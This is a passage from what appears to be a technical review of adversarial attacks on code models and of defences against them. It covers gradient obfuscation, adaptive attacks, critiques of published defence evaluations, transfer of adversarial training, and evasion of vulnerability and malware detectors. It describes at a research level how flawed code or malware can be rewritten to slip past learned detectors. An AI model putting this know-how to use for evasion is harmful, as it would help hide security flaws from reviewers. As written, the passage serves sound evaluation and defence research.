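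Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use gradients work better than attacks that do.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

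A defence that shows none of these signs may still be hiding its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist but warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

The signs are also harder to interpret for code. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that two of the attack tool CARROT's four variants are guided by gradients, but the variant that works best against transformers renames identifiers at random. This would suggest hidden gradients in an image model, but in a code model it may only mean that gradients are a poor guide when the search has to jump from one word to another.

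### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, inventors of new defences against adversarial examples nearly always tested them with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, and found every one substantially less robust than reported. Their attacks were simpler than the inventors' own and needed no new techniques. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

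Mixup Inference is the closest of these defences to ENBECOME. It blends the input with several randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores over the blends.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network without Mixup Inference | 42.5% |
| With Mixup Inference, attack ignores the blending | 63.4% |
| With Mixup Inference, inventors' adaptive attack | About 57% |
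| With Mixup Inference, attack includes the blending at every step | 43.9% |

The defence's inventors had run several attacks separately and averaged the resulting changes to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each gradient through the whole blending process, the apparent gain of 21 points shrank to about one.

Majority votes can fail too. EMPIR takes a vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities and lowered accuracy to 1.5%. Accuracy had been 13.5% in the original evaluation, even though the attack used there could make larger changes.

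### Attack the defended model afresh

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect programs that fool the undefended model and count how many still fool the defended one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains why this is misleading when a defence transforms the input before classifying it. The defended model may have different weaknesses from the original, and the old examples won't reveal them.

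Han and colleagues almost certainly tested ENBECOME this way, although their paper never says so outright. They define attack success as the share of a set of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, and they describe no attack that queries the voting model. When they varied the number of copies from 0 to 10,000, they used 1,000 programs "with adversarial examples generated by ALERT". With zero copies there is no vote, and the success rate was 47.0%, the same as for the undefended model.

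The computing time also suggests this. At the reported speed, a vote over 10,000 copies takes about 72 seconds. Running ALERT afresh with only 100 queries per program would have taken more than 80 days.

Han and colleagues also show that most randomly edited copies of an adversarial program get the correct label. But other names may still fool the model after such edits, and an attacker who knew about the vote would look for them. How much of ENBECOME's advantage would remain against such an attacker is unknown. Testing this is practical. Making and classifying 100 copies takes about two seconds, so an attack with 500 queries on each of 200 programs would take two to three days.

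Adversarial examples made for one model can prove that another is vulnerable, but a low success rate proves little about its robustness. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) reports that many adversarial programs made for a small seq2seq model also fool large language models. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tests adversarially fine-tuned code search models on two fixed sets of attacks, one made for the original CodeT5+ model and the other for a different model, OASIS. A mixed form of fine-tuning improved resistance to both sets while keeping search quality high, but these results don't show how well the fine-tuned model would resist an attack designed for it.

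### Include the defence's randomness

If a defence edits the program at random, the attacker should look for the rewrite that does the most damage on average over those edits:

$$\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_t\,[L(f(t(x')), y)]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites, $t$ is a random edit that the defence makes, and $L$ is the loss. The tester estimates the average from several draws of $t$ for each candidate rewrite.

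If a defence edits the code at random, the final score needs to be measured with new random edits, because a search that tries hundreds of candidates will find some that worked only because the earlier edits happened to favour the attack. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by also reporting a stricter score, which counted an attack on a randomised defence only if it worked ten times out of ten.

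Vote shares provide little guidance for an attack, so the tester should attack the average of the model's raw scores, as Zeng and colleagues did with RanMASK. The tester should then check the result against the actual vote.

If a defence has a certificate, the tester can run the same attack inside the certified radius. If the attack reliably succeeds there more often than the certificate's small error rate allows, the certificate is wrong.

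### Target abstention and preprocessing

An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the correct answer. If the model can abstain, this often makes it do so, and the tester records a failed attack. A better test uses one attack to find a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the abstention threshold, and another to make the model abstain on a program it had answered correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues did the first of these with a speech recogniser that rejects a recording if the transcript of its first part doesn't match the start of the full transcript. They searched for recordings that produced the wrong text and passed this check. The attack succeeded every time, with changes slightly larger than those needed without the check (a median of 46 units of loudness instead of 41).

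Preprocessing is easier to deal with when testing code models than image models, because many attacks on code need no gradients. The tester can run each rewritten program through the whole system and check the final answer. However, the rewrites have to change something that still reaches the model after preprocessing. If the defence replaces variable names with placeholders, the model will get a perfect score against an attack that renames variables. A useful test would, for example, reorder statements or rename functions instead.

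### Keep searching, and report how success grows

Stopping an attack too early can make a defence look much better than it is. One of the thirteen defences was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. Tramèr and colleagues began with the inventors' own attack and improved it step by step:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
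| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

Any single figure from this table would have been misleading, so testers should plot attack success against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search was too short. Athalye and colleagues add that testers shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computation, since making each attack ten times slower doesn't make the model more robust. Comparisons between defences also need equal attack budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unequal budgets, mismatched models and unverified attack code are still common in tests of robustness.

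A long random search can still miss rare weaknesses. Suppose that exactly one of 5,000 names for a variable fools the model. Then 1,300 random tries have only a 23% chance of finding it:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1300} \approx 0.23$$

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reports that random text inserted into comments evaded the detectors in 13.2% of cases, while text of the same length chosen with gradients did so in 91.5%. However, random renaming was the strongest variant of CARROT against transformers, so a tester can't know in advance which kind of search will do better and should run both. If the guided search does no better than the random one with the same number of queries, it needs improvement before anyone relies on its result.

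### Combine rewrites, and combine attacks

A model may resist renaming and dead statements separately but fail when an attacker uses both. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) presents Strike, which first changes a program's structure and then renames its identifiers. The renaming search accepts some changes that don't help immediately, because they may lead to a combination that does.

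When testers run several attacks, they should count a program as robust only if it survives all of them. Han and colleagues instead average the success rates of their three attacks on defect detection, which gives 9.74% for ENBECOME. If the attacks covered the same programs, at least one succeeded on between 11.7% of them (if the strongest attack's successes include all the others) and 29.2% (if no two attacks succeeded on the same program). The published figures don't show where in this range the true share lies.

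### Bielik and Vechev's two figures

Bielik and Vechev tested their type-inference models more thoroughly than most. They tried 1,300 sets of changes on every sample, compared with 20 in each round of training. The first 1,000 sets contained only renamings and substitutions of single words, and the other 300 added structural changes such as dead code and extra parameters. They also skipped changes that couldn't affect the prediction through the graph's remaining edges, so the search accounted for part of the defence. The search was otherwise random, although they also describe one guided by gradients.

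The abstract of their February 2020 preprint reported about 84% robustness, while the version published later that year reports 67.0% for the best model that never abstains. The published version doesn't mention the earlier figure or explain the difference. A stricter test is a plausible reason, since a wider set of rewrites or a longer search would lower the score of an unchanged model. Changes to the models, the data or the way of counting abstentions could also have contributed. We therefore can't tell from the two figures how much robustness a stronger attack removed. The figure to use is 67.0%, because it comes from the published test.

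### How published defences measure up

The table applies the checks to four defences.

| Defence | Tested afresh on the defended model? | Search for damaging rewrites | Kinds of rewrite | Main gap in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | Yes | One gradient step for words, random places | Eight, up to five in a row | A stronger search for words and places |
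| Abstention and edge removal (Bielik and Vechev) | Yes | Random, 1,300 tries | Renaming, substitutions and structural changes | A guided search |
| CREAM (Gao and colleagues) | Yes | None, random names | Renaming only | Any search for the worst name |
| ENBECOME (Han and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | Guided by the undefended model | Renaming, plus structural changes in one attack | An attack on the vote |

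Han and colleagues used the same definition of attack success for SPACE and RoPGen. If those models were also tested on examples made for the undefended model, their scores probably overstate their robustness too.

Independent attempts to break a defence of a code model are rare. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done the same for a range of defences for code. The clearest case is *STRATA* (2020), which presents a simple attack that uses no gradients and tests it on a code2seq model trained with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method.

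| F1 of code2seq on java-small | No attack | Gradient attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial training | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training against the gradient attack added 9.9 points under that attack but only 2.8 under STRATA. STRATA, the simpler attack, was slightly stronger than the gradient attack even on the normally trained model. On the adversarially trained model it was stronger by more than ten points, which matches one of the five signs of hidden gradients. The training may have made the gradients less useful, or it may have taught the model to resist only the kinds of names that the gradient attack tends to choose. Either way, testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the gain look more than three times as large as it was under STRATA.

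## Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

Training against one attack is of limited use if an attacker can switch to another. Robustness might carry over to longer sequences of the same rewrites, a different method of searching for the worst rewrite, a different kind of rewrite, or a different model or programming language.

Some kinds of transfer have been studied more than others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models, trained on single rewrites, lost less performance under sequences of five rewrites than ordinary models did. Several studies compare methods of searching for attacks, mostly renaming attacks. There is less evidence on whether training on renaming helps against structural changes, and very little on other models. Henkel's results for other languages compare models only on unattacked code.

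### Four ways to search

MHM, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, picks an identifier and a new name at random. It then computes

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - p'}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for the correct answer before and after the renaming. If $\alpha$ is at least 1, MHM keeps the new name. Otherwise it keeps it with probability $\alpha$, so the search sometimes accepts a step backwards and can escape from dead ends.

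*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents CARROT, which uses gradients to guide its search. One version, I-CARROT, renames identifiers, and another, S-CARROT, changes statements.

ALERT (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*) renames variables using only names that look natural in the program. It starts with the variables that most affect the model's confidence. If replacing them one after another fails, it uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate sets of renamings.

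The CODA attack, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), uses training programs from the class that the model ranks second most likely for the input program. It rewrites the input program's loops, branches and calculations to resemble those training programs, then renames its identifiers using names from them.

### Retraining on one attack and testing on another

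All four groups tried to make models more robust by attacking a trained model, adding the resulting programs to the training data and training again. This is closer to data augmentation than to min-max training, because most or all of the added programs were chosen to fool an earlier version of the model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained models on about 39,000 C and C++ programs plus 2,000 MHM examples. The models classified each program by which of 104 programming problems it solved. The retrained models were tested only against new MHM attacks, whose success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% for an LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% for the tree-based ASTNN. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the LSTM and fell by 0.1 for ASTNN.

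The ALERT and CODA studies tested other attacks, but only with stored examples that had fooled the original model. The table shows the share of attacked programs that the retrained models got right.

| Retrained on | Models and tasks | Tested on MHM | Tested on CARROT | Tested on ALERT | Tested on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | LSTM, program classification | 53.6% | – | – | – |
| MHM | ASTNN, program classification | 45.3% | – | – | – |
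| ALERT | CodeBERT, three tasks | 67.9% | – | 87.6% | – |
| ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, three tasks | 75.9% | – | 92.3% | – |
| CARROT | Three models, five tasks | – | 56.4% | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| ALERT | Three models, five tasks | – | 46.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| CODA | Three models, five tasks | – | 62.2% | 65.7% | 74.0% |

Before retraining, the LSTM's accuracy under MHM was 28.7% and the ASTNN's was 7.9%. Every other row starts at zero because the tests used only programs that had fooled the original model. The three tasks are vulnerability prediction, clone detection and authorship attribution. The CODA study added program classification and defect prediction, and used CodeT5 as well as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

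On average, much of the benefit carried over. Models retrained on ALERT corrected 46.6% of the CARROT examples, compared with 56.4% for models retrained on CARROT itself. Models retrained on CARROT corrected 51.6% of the ALERT examples, compared with 58.9% for models retrained on ALERT.

The averages include some large gaps, however. For CodeBERT on clone detection, retraining on CARROT corrected 83.2% of the CARROT examples, while retraining on ALERT corrected only 42.3%. Retraining on CODA corrected 89.8% of the CODA examples, while retraining on CARROT corrected 38.5%.

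Yang and colleagues' test comes closest to changing only the attack's search method. They used a version of MHM that draws its names from the same pool as ALERT, so the style of the names can't explain why CodeBERT retrained on ALERT did about 20 points worse on the MHM examples. One possible reason is that ALERT changes fewer variables per program, so retraining included fewer examples with many unfamiliar names at once.

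### The same test with very different results

For CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, Yang and colleagues report that retraining on ALERT corrected 88.1% of the stored ALERT examples. The CODA study reports 26.3% for the same model, dataset and attack. For GraphCodeBERT, the figures are 89.0% and 17.4%, respectively.

The number of added examples probably explains most of this. Yang and colleagues attacked the training set of 21,854 functions and added one example for each function that had a variable to rename and that the model got right. The CODA study attacked half of the test set, which yielded at most 1,366 examples. Since the amount of retraining data may matter more than the choice of attack, comparisons are safest within a single study.

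Testing on stored examples also exaggerates robustness. These attacks stop as soon as the model makes a mistake, so many of the examples are only just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Any retraining moves that boundary and could correct some of them by chance. A useful control, which neither study reports, would be to retrain on ordinary code with a different random seed and count how many stored examples the new model gets right.

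### From renaming to structural changes

In a better test, Zhang, Fu and colleagues retrained LSTM and ASTNN models on examples from MHM, I-CARROT, S-CARROT or both versions of CARROT, then ran several attacks afresh against each retrained model. The tasks were program classification and clone detection.

Training only on renaming sometimes failed to help against changes to statements, and vice versa. In one case, retraining the clone-detection LSTM on the renaming attack MHM reduced its score under the statement-level attack S-CARROT to 87% of what it had been. Risse and Böhme also found that vulnerability detectors trained on one kind of rewrite can fail on another.

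A defence that covers only renaming leaves a model vulnerable to structural changes, which can also do a lot of damage. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) sorted about two dozen rewrites for each of Java and Python into five groups. The two groups that most harmed transformers' performance were renaming and inserting or deleting statements.

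CODA examples mostly test robustness to renaming, although the attack also changes program structure. On CodeBERT, the full attack succeeded on 73.0% of programs, compared with 62.7% without structural changes and 35.1% without renaming. The ALERT-trained models' 58.2% on CODA examples may therefore come mostly from resisting its renamings.

### SPACE and RoPGen against three attacks

SPACE trains on small shifts in identifier embeddings, and RoPGen trains on programs rewritten in other programmers' styles. Han and colleagues' comparison on CodeBERT tests both defences against MHM, ALERT and CODA, which neither uses in training. The next table shows how much each defence reduced the attack success rate, as a share of the undefended model's rate.

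| Attack | SPACE, defect detection | SPACE, clone detection | RoPGen, defect detection | RoPGen, clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 35% | 34% | 43% | 75% |
| ALERT | 36% | 40% | 54% | 78% |
| CODA | 35% | 45% | 47% | 72% |

The reductions are similar for all three attacks, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a particular search method. The remaining success rates vary more between attacks. In clone detection, CODA fooled the undefended model on 38.1% of its examples, the model trained with SPACE on 21.0% and the one trained with RoPGen on 10.5%. MHM's success rates against the same models were 8.7%, 5.8% and 2.2%. Han and colleagues report an average of 3.52% for RoPGen over the three attacks, but their individual figures average 5.54%.

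Han and colleagues probably used examples made for the undefended model, so these results share the weakness of the other tests with stored examples. The reductions could be similar across attacks partly because retraining corrects a similar share of borderline examples whichever attack produced them.

### Why robustness can carry over

In one of Zhang, Li and colleagues' examples, a program contained the identifier `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", which revealed what the program did. When MHM renamed it `maxindex`, the model gave a wrong answer. Retraining on renamed programs weakens the link between such names and the answers, so the model has to rely more on the rest of the code.

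They explain this with definitions from research on images. Suppose there are two possible answers, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f(x)$ is a number computed from the program. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed rewrite:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{x' \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x')\Big] \ge \gamma$$

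Here $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites. The presence of `sushu` is a useful feature but not a robust one, because an attacker can remove the name. The number of nested loops doesn't change when an attacker renames variables.

The second condition doesn't depend on the search method, so a model that used only features unaffected by renaming would resist MHM, ALERT and every other renaming attack equally well. But the same features could become fragile if $\Delta(x)$ were changed to include structural rewrites, so this argument doesn't show that robustness would carry over to other kinds of rewrite.

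The retrained models' predictions still depended on identifier names. MHM, which only renames identifiers, fooled the retrained LSTM on 46.4% of programs and the retrained ASTNN on 54.7%.

### Why it can fail

A model can learn to recognise the attack instead of learning to ignore names. Four programmers rated how natural the names substituted by two attacks, MHM and ALERT, looked in 100 C functions, on a scale from 1 to 5. MHM's names averaged 1.86 and ALERT's close to 4. A model retrained on MHM might therefore learn to ignore names only when they look odd, which wouldn't help against ALERT. Likewise, if an attack always inserts the same dead statement, the model can learn to ignore that statement and still make errors when a different one is inserted.

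*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) studies an attack that modifies code to make it look more relevant to a search query. The researchers fine-tuned a model with this modified code as examples of wrong search results. Afterwards, the modifications lowered the code's similarity to the query instead of raising it. A model that ignored the modifications would have shown no change, so this one may have learned to penalise the marks left by the attack. The same happened with examples made for another model, OASIS, so the defence carried over to attacks made on a different model. But the attack method was the same and may have left similar marks.

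Robustness to one attack can also fail to carry over to another because the two attacks require the model to use different evidence. Suppose a model can rely on names, the form of the loops, or the program's data flow. One attack changes the names and the other changes the form of the loops. Each can always make the evidence it changes point to the wrong answer, but neither can change the data flow.

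| Evidence the model uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under renaming | Accuracy under loop rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Form of the loops | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Data flow | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training against renaming alone teaches the model to rely on the form of the loops, since this gives the highest accuracy under renaming. Its accuracy under loop rewrites then falls from 90% to zero. Something similar may have happened to the LSTM that did worse under S-CARROT after training on MHM. Training against both attacks teaches the model to rely on data flow instead, which protects against either attack but lowers accuracy under renaming by 10 points.

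In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved for a simple statistical model that robustness to some types of image change must trade off against robustness to others. They found similar trade-offs in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their proof doesn't cover programs, and nobody seems to have proved a similar result for renaming and structural rewrites.

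### Training on several attacks at once

If the model must resist attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$, training can use the most damaging of their results for each program:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i} L(w, a_i(x), y)\Big]$$

Training can instead use the average loss over all the attacks. Both methods run every attack on every program, so the compute needed for each attack's search adds up.

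For images, Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained on several attacks were less robust to each attack than models trained on that attack alone. A model trained on three types of change to handwritten digits had only 50% robust accuracy, partly because training had made the gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples. Mixing two types of change in one image lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models further. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points. Doing so could have lowered the accuracies they reported.

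For code, the results are more encouraging, but the tests are weaker. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues retrained models on both I-CARROT and S-CARROT, average performance under attack rose to between 1.6 and 3.4 times its earlier level, depending on the model and task. Estimated worst-case performance, based on both versions of CARROT, rose to an average of 5.3 times its earlier level, compared with 3.1 times after retraining on MHM. The combined training had an advantage in this comparison because it used the same attacks as the test and two to three times as many adversarial examples.

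Estimated robustness improved most for the LSTM on program classification, rising about 14-fold from 1.4% to 19.4%, but the model still failed on most programs.

Training on an attack that combines several kinds of rewrites may also help robustness carry over to other attacks. Models retrained on CODA, which changes both structure and names, had the best average results on all three sets of stored examples. They did better on CARROT examples than the models retrained on CARROT. But CODA is also a stronger attack, and the study doesn't separate the effect of its strength from the effect of its varied rewrites. CODA fooled the three original models on 71% to 74% of programs on average, compared with 34% to 47% for the other two attacks, so more of its training examples had exposed a real mistake.

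*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Strike, which also combines structural changes with renaming. In vulnerability detection, fine-tuning on Strike examples gave the best results against every attack tested. In clone detection, some models trained on examples from another attack did best against that attack. The gains were smaller in code summarization. This study also used stored examples.

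Clean accuracy fell little, if at all, in these studies. The 15 models in the CODA study averaged 86.8% before retraining and between 86.4% and 86.9% afterwards, depending on the attack. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues tried adding between 1,000 and 3,000 MHM examples and found that, beyond a certain number, more examples kept making the models more robust but tended to make them less accurate.

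Making the adversarial examples also takes time. I-CARROT took an average of 10.4 seconds to make each example against ASTNN in clone detection. Zhang, Fu and colleagues estimate that attacking about 41,600 training programs at this speed would take five days, before any retraining, so they attacked only a random sample. A second attack requires another set of examples, and full min-max training would have to repeat both attacks as the model changes.

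## Can vulnerability detectors be trained to resist evasive rewriting?

An attacker could gain more by making a vulnerability detector miss a security flaw than by making a model misname a method. Some software teams run a detector on new code before merging it, so an attacker could rewrite a flawed function until the detector passes it.

A missed flaw may let an attacker into a system, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. But safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones, so a detector that flags too many safe ones soon becomes useless. A detector can resist attacks simply by flagging more code, so a fair test of robust training needs to measure the rates of both missed flaws and false alarms.

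### Malware detectors came first

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied min-max training to programs two years before Ramakrishnan and colleagues did so for source code. Their detector's input is a list of 22,761 Windows functions rather than code, with each function marked 1 if the program calls it and 0 otherwise. The adversary may only change 0s to 1s, because a call can be added without changing what the program does, while removing one could break the malware.

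The training objective treats the two classes differently:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{\text{malware } x} \max_{\bar x \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar x, 1) \; + \sum_{\text{harmless } x} L(\theta, x, 0)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, $S(x)$ is the set of lists the adversary can make from $x$, and the labels 1 and 0 mean malicious and harmless. The maximum applies only to malware, because developers of harmless programs have no reason to make them look malicious.

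Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four gradient-guided searches. Two take small steps through fractional values and then round them to 0 or 1, using either a fixed threshold or random ones. The other two add calls directly, either several at a time or one at a time. The table shows how much malware each trained detector missed, including under an older attack by Grosse and colleagues, which differs from all four searches.

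| Search used in training | No attack | Same search | Most damaging of the four | Grosse and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | – | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Small steps, fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Small steps, random rounding | 5.7% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 35.0% |
| Several calls at a time | 7.6% | 7.6% | 39.6% | 68.4% |
| One call at a time | 7.6% | 7.9% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

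Every detector resisted the search it had trained on, but only the one trained with random rounding resisted all four well. Random rounding also produced the most varied training data, with about four times as many different malware samples as ordinary training. It raised the false alarm rate from 8.2% to 11.8%, but overall accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.3%.

### Two classifiers that have to agree

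In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) used a tool called Tigress to rewrite C programs in eight ways, such as splitting one function into several. They tested four detectors, including SySeVR, which analyzes small groups of related statements instead of whole functions. SySeVR missed 9.9% of the flaws in the original programs and about 75% in the rewritten ones.

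The ZigZag training method divides a detector into a feature generator $F$, which turns code into a vector, and two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that each use this vector to predict whether the code is vulnerable. All three first learn from the original programs. Training then alternates between two steps.

In the first step, $F$ stays fixed and the classifiers minimise

$$L_c(X) - L_h(X'')$$

where $L_c(X)$ is their loss on the original programs $X$, $X''$ contains the rewritten programs that at least one classifier gets wrong, and $L_h$ is the average difference between the two predicted probabilities. The classifiers therefore learn to disagree about the difficult rewrites while staying correct on the originals. In the second step, the classifiers stay fixed and $F$ learns to make them agree on all the rewritten programs $X'$:

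$$\min_F \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim X'}\,\big|c_1(x', F) - c_2(x', F)\big|$$

Suppose the classifiers give a rewritten function probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. $F$ may most easily close the gap by making the function's vector resemble those of original programs, on which both classifiers already agree. However, this second loss doesn't use the correct answer, so it is just as low when both classifiers agree on a wrong one.

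The researchers trained on three of the eight rewrites and tested on the original programs and all eight rewritten versions. These are the results for SySeVR:

| Training | Safe code flagged | Flaws missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs only | 19.9% | 68.1% | 35.7 |
| Originals and rewritten copies | About 16% | About 32% | 69.8 |
| ZigZag | 8.4% | 19.2% | 81.7 |

Adding the rewritten copies to ordinary training raised F1 by 34 points, compared with 46 for ZigZag. This is data augmentation, although Li and colleagues call it conventional adversarial training. ZigZag took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 4.7 for augmentation and 2.5 for ordinary training. On unmodified programs, ZigZag raised F1 for two of the four detectors and lowered it for the other two, with changes ranging from −2.7 to +3.9 points.

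For SySeVR, the protection carried over almost completely to unfamiliar rewrites, with an average F1 of 82.5 on the three rewrites used in training and 79.5 on the other five. But the same tool made all eight rewrites, and it may leave similar patterns in all the code it changes. In the researchers' example, splitting a function also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, arrays into pointers and named constants into numbers.

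An attacker needs only one rewrite that works, and by that standard the results are weaker. SySeVR missed 19 known flaws in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL after the code was rewritten. With ZigZag, it detected each of them in at least one rewritten form, but it still missed 12 in another.

### When the test uses a different rewrite

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested more directly whether the benefit of training on rewritten code carries over. They used 11 transformations, which fall into these groups:

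- **Names:** rename the parameters or the function.
- **Order and structure:** reorder the parameters, or move the body into a separate function.
- **Added code:** insert code that never runs, or define an extra function and call it.
- **Comments and spacing:** insert a comment, insert white space, remove all comments, or add code from the training set as a comment.
- **Mixture:** apply one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function.

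They applied these to six pre-trained transformers fine-tuned on Devign, a dataset of 26,400 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. The table gives each detector's accuracy on unmodified functions and the average change, in percentage points, across the rewriting transformations.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Ordinary training | Trained on the same rewrite | Trained on a different rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
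| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Average | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

Training detectors on the same rewrite used to test them recovered an average of 69.0% of the lost accuracy, while training on a different one made the loss 30.2% larger. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, rewriting lowered F1 by 4.3 points after ordinary training, 0.8 after training on the same rewrite and 5.9 after training on a different one. Risse and Böhme report a recovery of 66.2% and an additional loss of 77.5% on this dataset. The 77.5% is large for a 1.6-point increase in F1 loss because it averages the detectors' relative changes, and some detectors had lost very little to begin with.

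They conclude that the detectors overfit to whichever rewrite is used in training. That is probably right, but the design exaggerates the harm because it replaces every training function with a rewritten version instead of adding rewritten copies to the originals. A detector trained this way never sees ordinary code, so when it is tested on a different rewrite, both the rewrite and the underlying code are unfamiliar. Keeping the originals in the training set might have removed the additional loss, though it wouldn't necessarily have produced a gain.

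Detectors trained on a random mixture of nine transformations recovered part of their lost performance when tested on the tenth. However, the tenth was often not entirely new to them, because some of the transformations are closely related, such as the different ways of adding comments.

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the transformation. Changing white space or renaming altered accuracy by about a point or less, while defining an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector. The new names were random, so the small effect of renaming shows only that the detectors are robust to it on average.

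### Telling a flaw from its patch

A detector that flags every function as vulnerable is perfectly robust to rewriting, so a useful detector must also change its answer when the flaw is fixed. Risse and Böhme tested whether detectors do this using VulnPatchPairs, a dataset that pairs each vulnerable function from Devign with its patched version. Half of its 26,200 functions are vulnerable, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

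| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy | Range over six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 65.7% | 63.3% to 69.3% |
| Devign | Pairs | 43.4% | 29.4% to 52.7% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 59.8% | 57.1% to 61.6% |
| Pairs | Devign | 55.9% | 54.6% to 57.5% |

After standard training, no detector did much better than guessing on the pairs. A detector that gives both versions the same answer scores exactly 50%, so CodeBERT, with 29.4%, must have flagged the patched version more often than the vulnerable one. Patches often add checks, and the detectors may have learned to associate checks with vulnerable functions. Training on the pairs raised scores to only about 60%.

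Rewriting the code lowered the detectors' accuracy by 2.5 points from about 66%, but most of that accuracy seems to rest on something other than the flaw itself. Restoring the lost points makes a detector more consistent without making it better at finding flaws.

### What the labels are worth

Datasets such as Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul start from commits that fixed a vulnerability, and label every function changed in those commits as vulnerable. But these commits often change functions that had no flaw. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a commit to the compression library zstd that changed four functions, all of which BigVul labels as vulnerable. One lacked a size check, while the other three only received extra logging statements.

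In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) read 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found a real vulnerability in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Human checks also vary, as Risse and Böhme had earlier confirmed 68 of 100 labels from Devign.

Zhang and Chen checked labels by running the code. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, rebuilt old versions of each program and tried to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets.

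| Dataset | Flaw confirmed | Label rejected | Undecided or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
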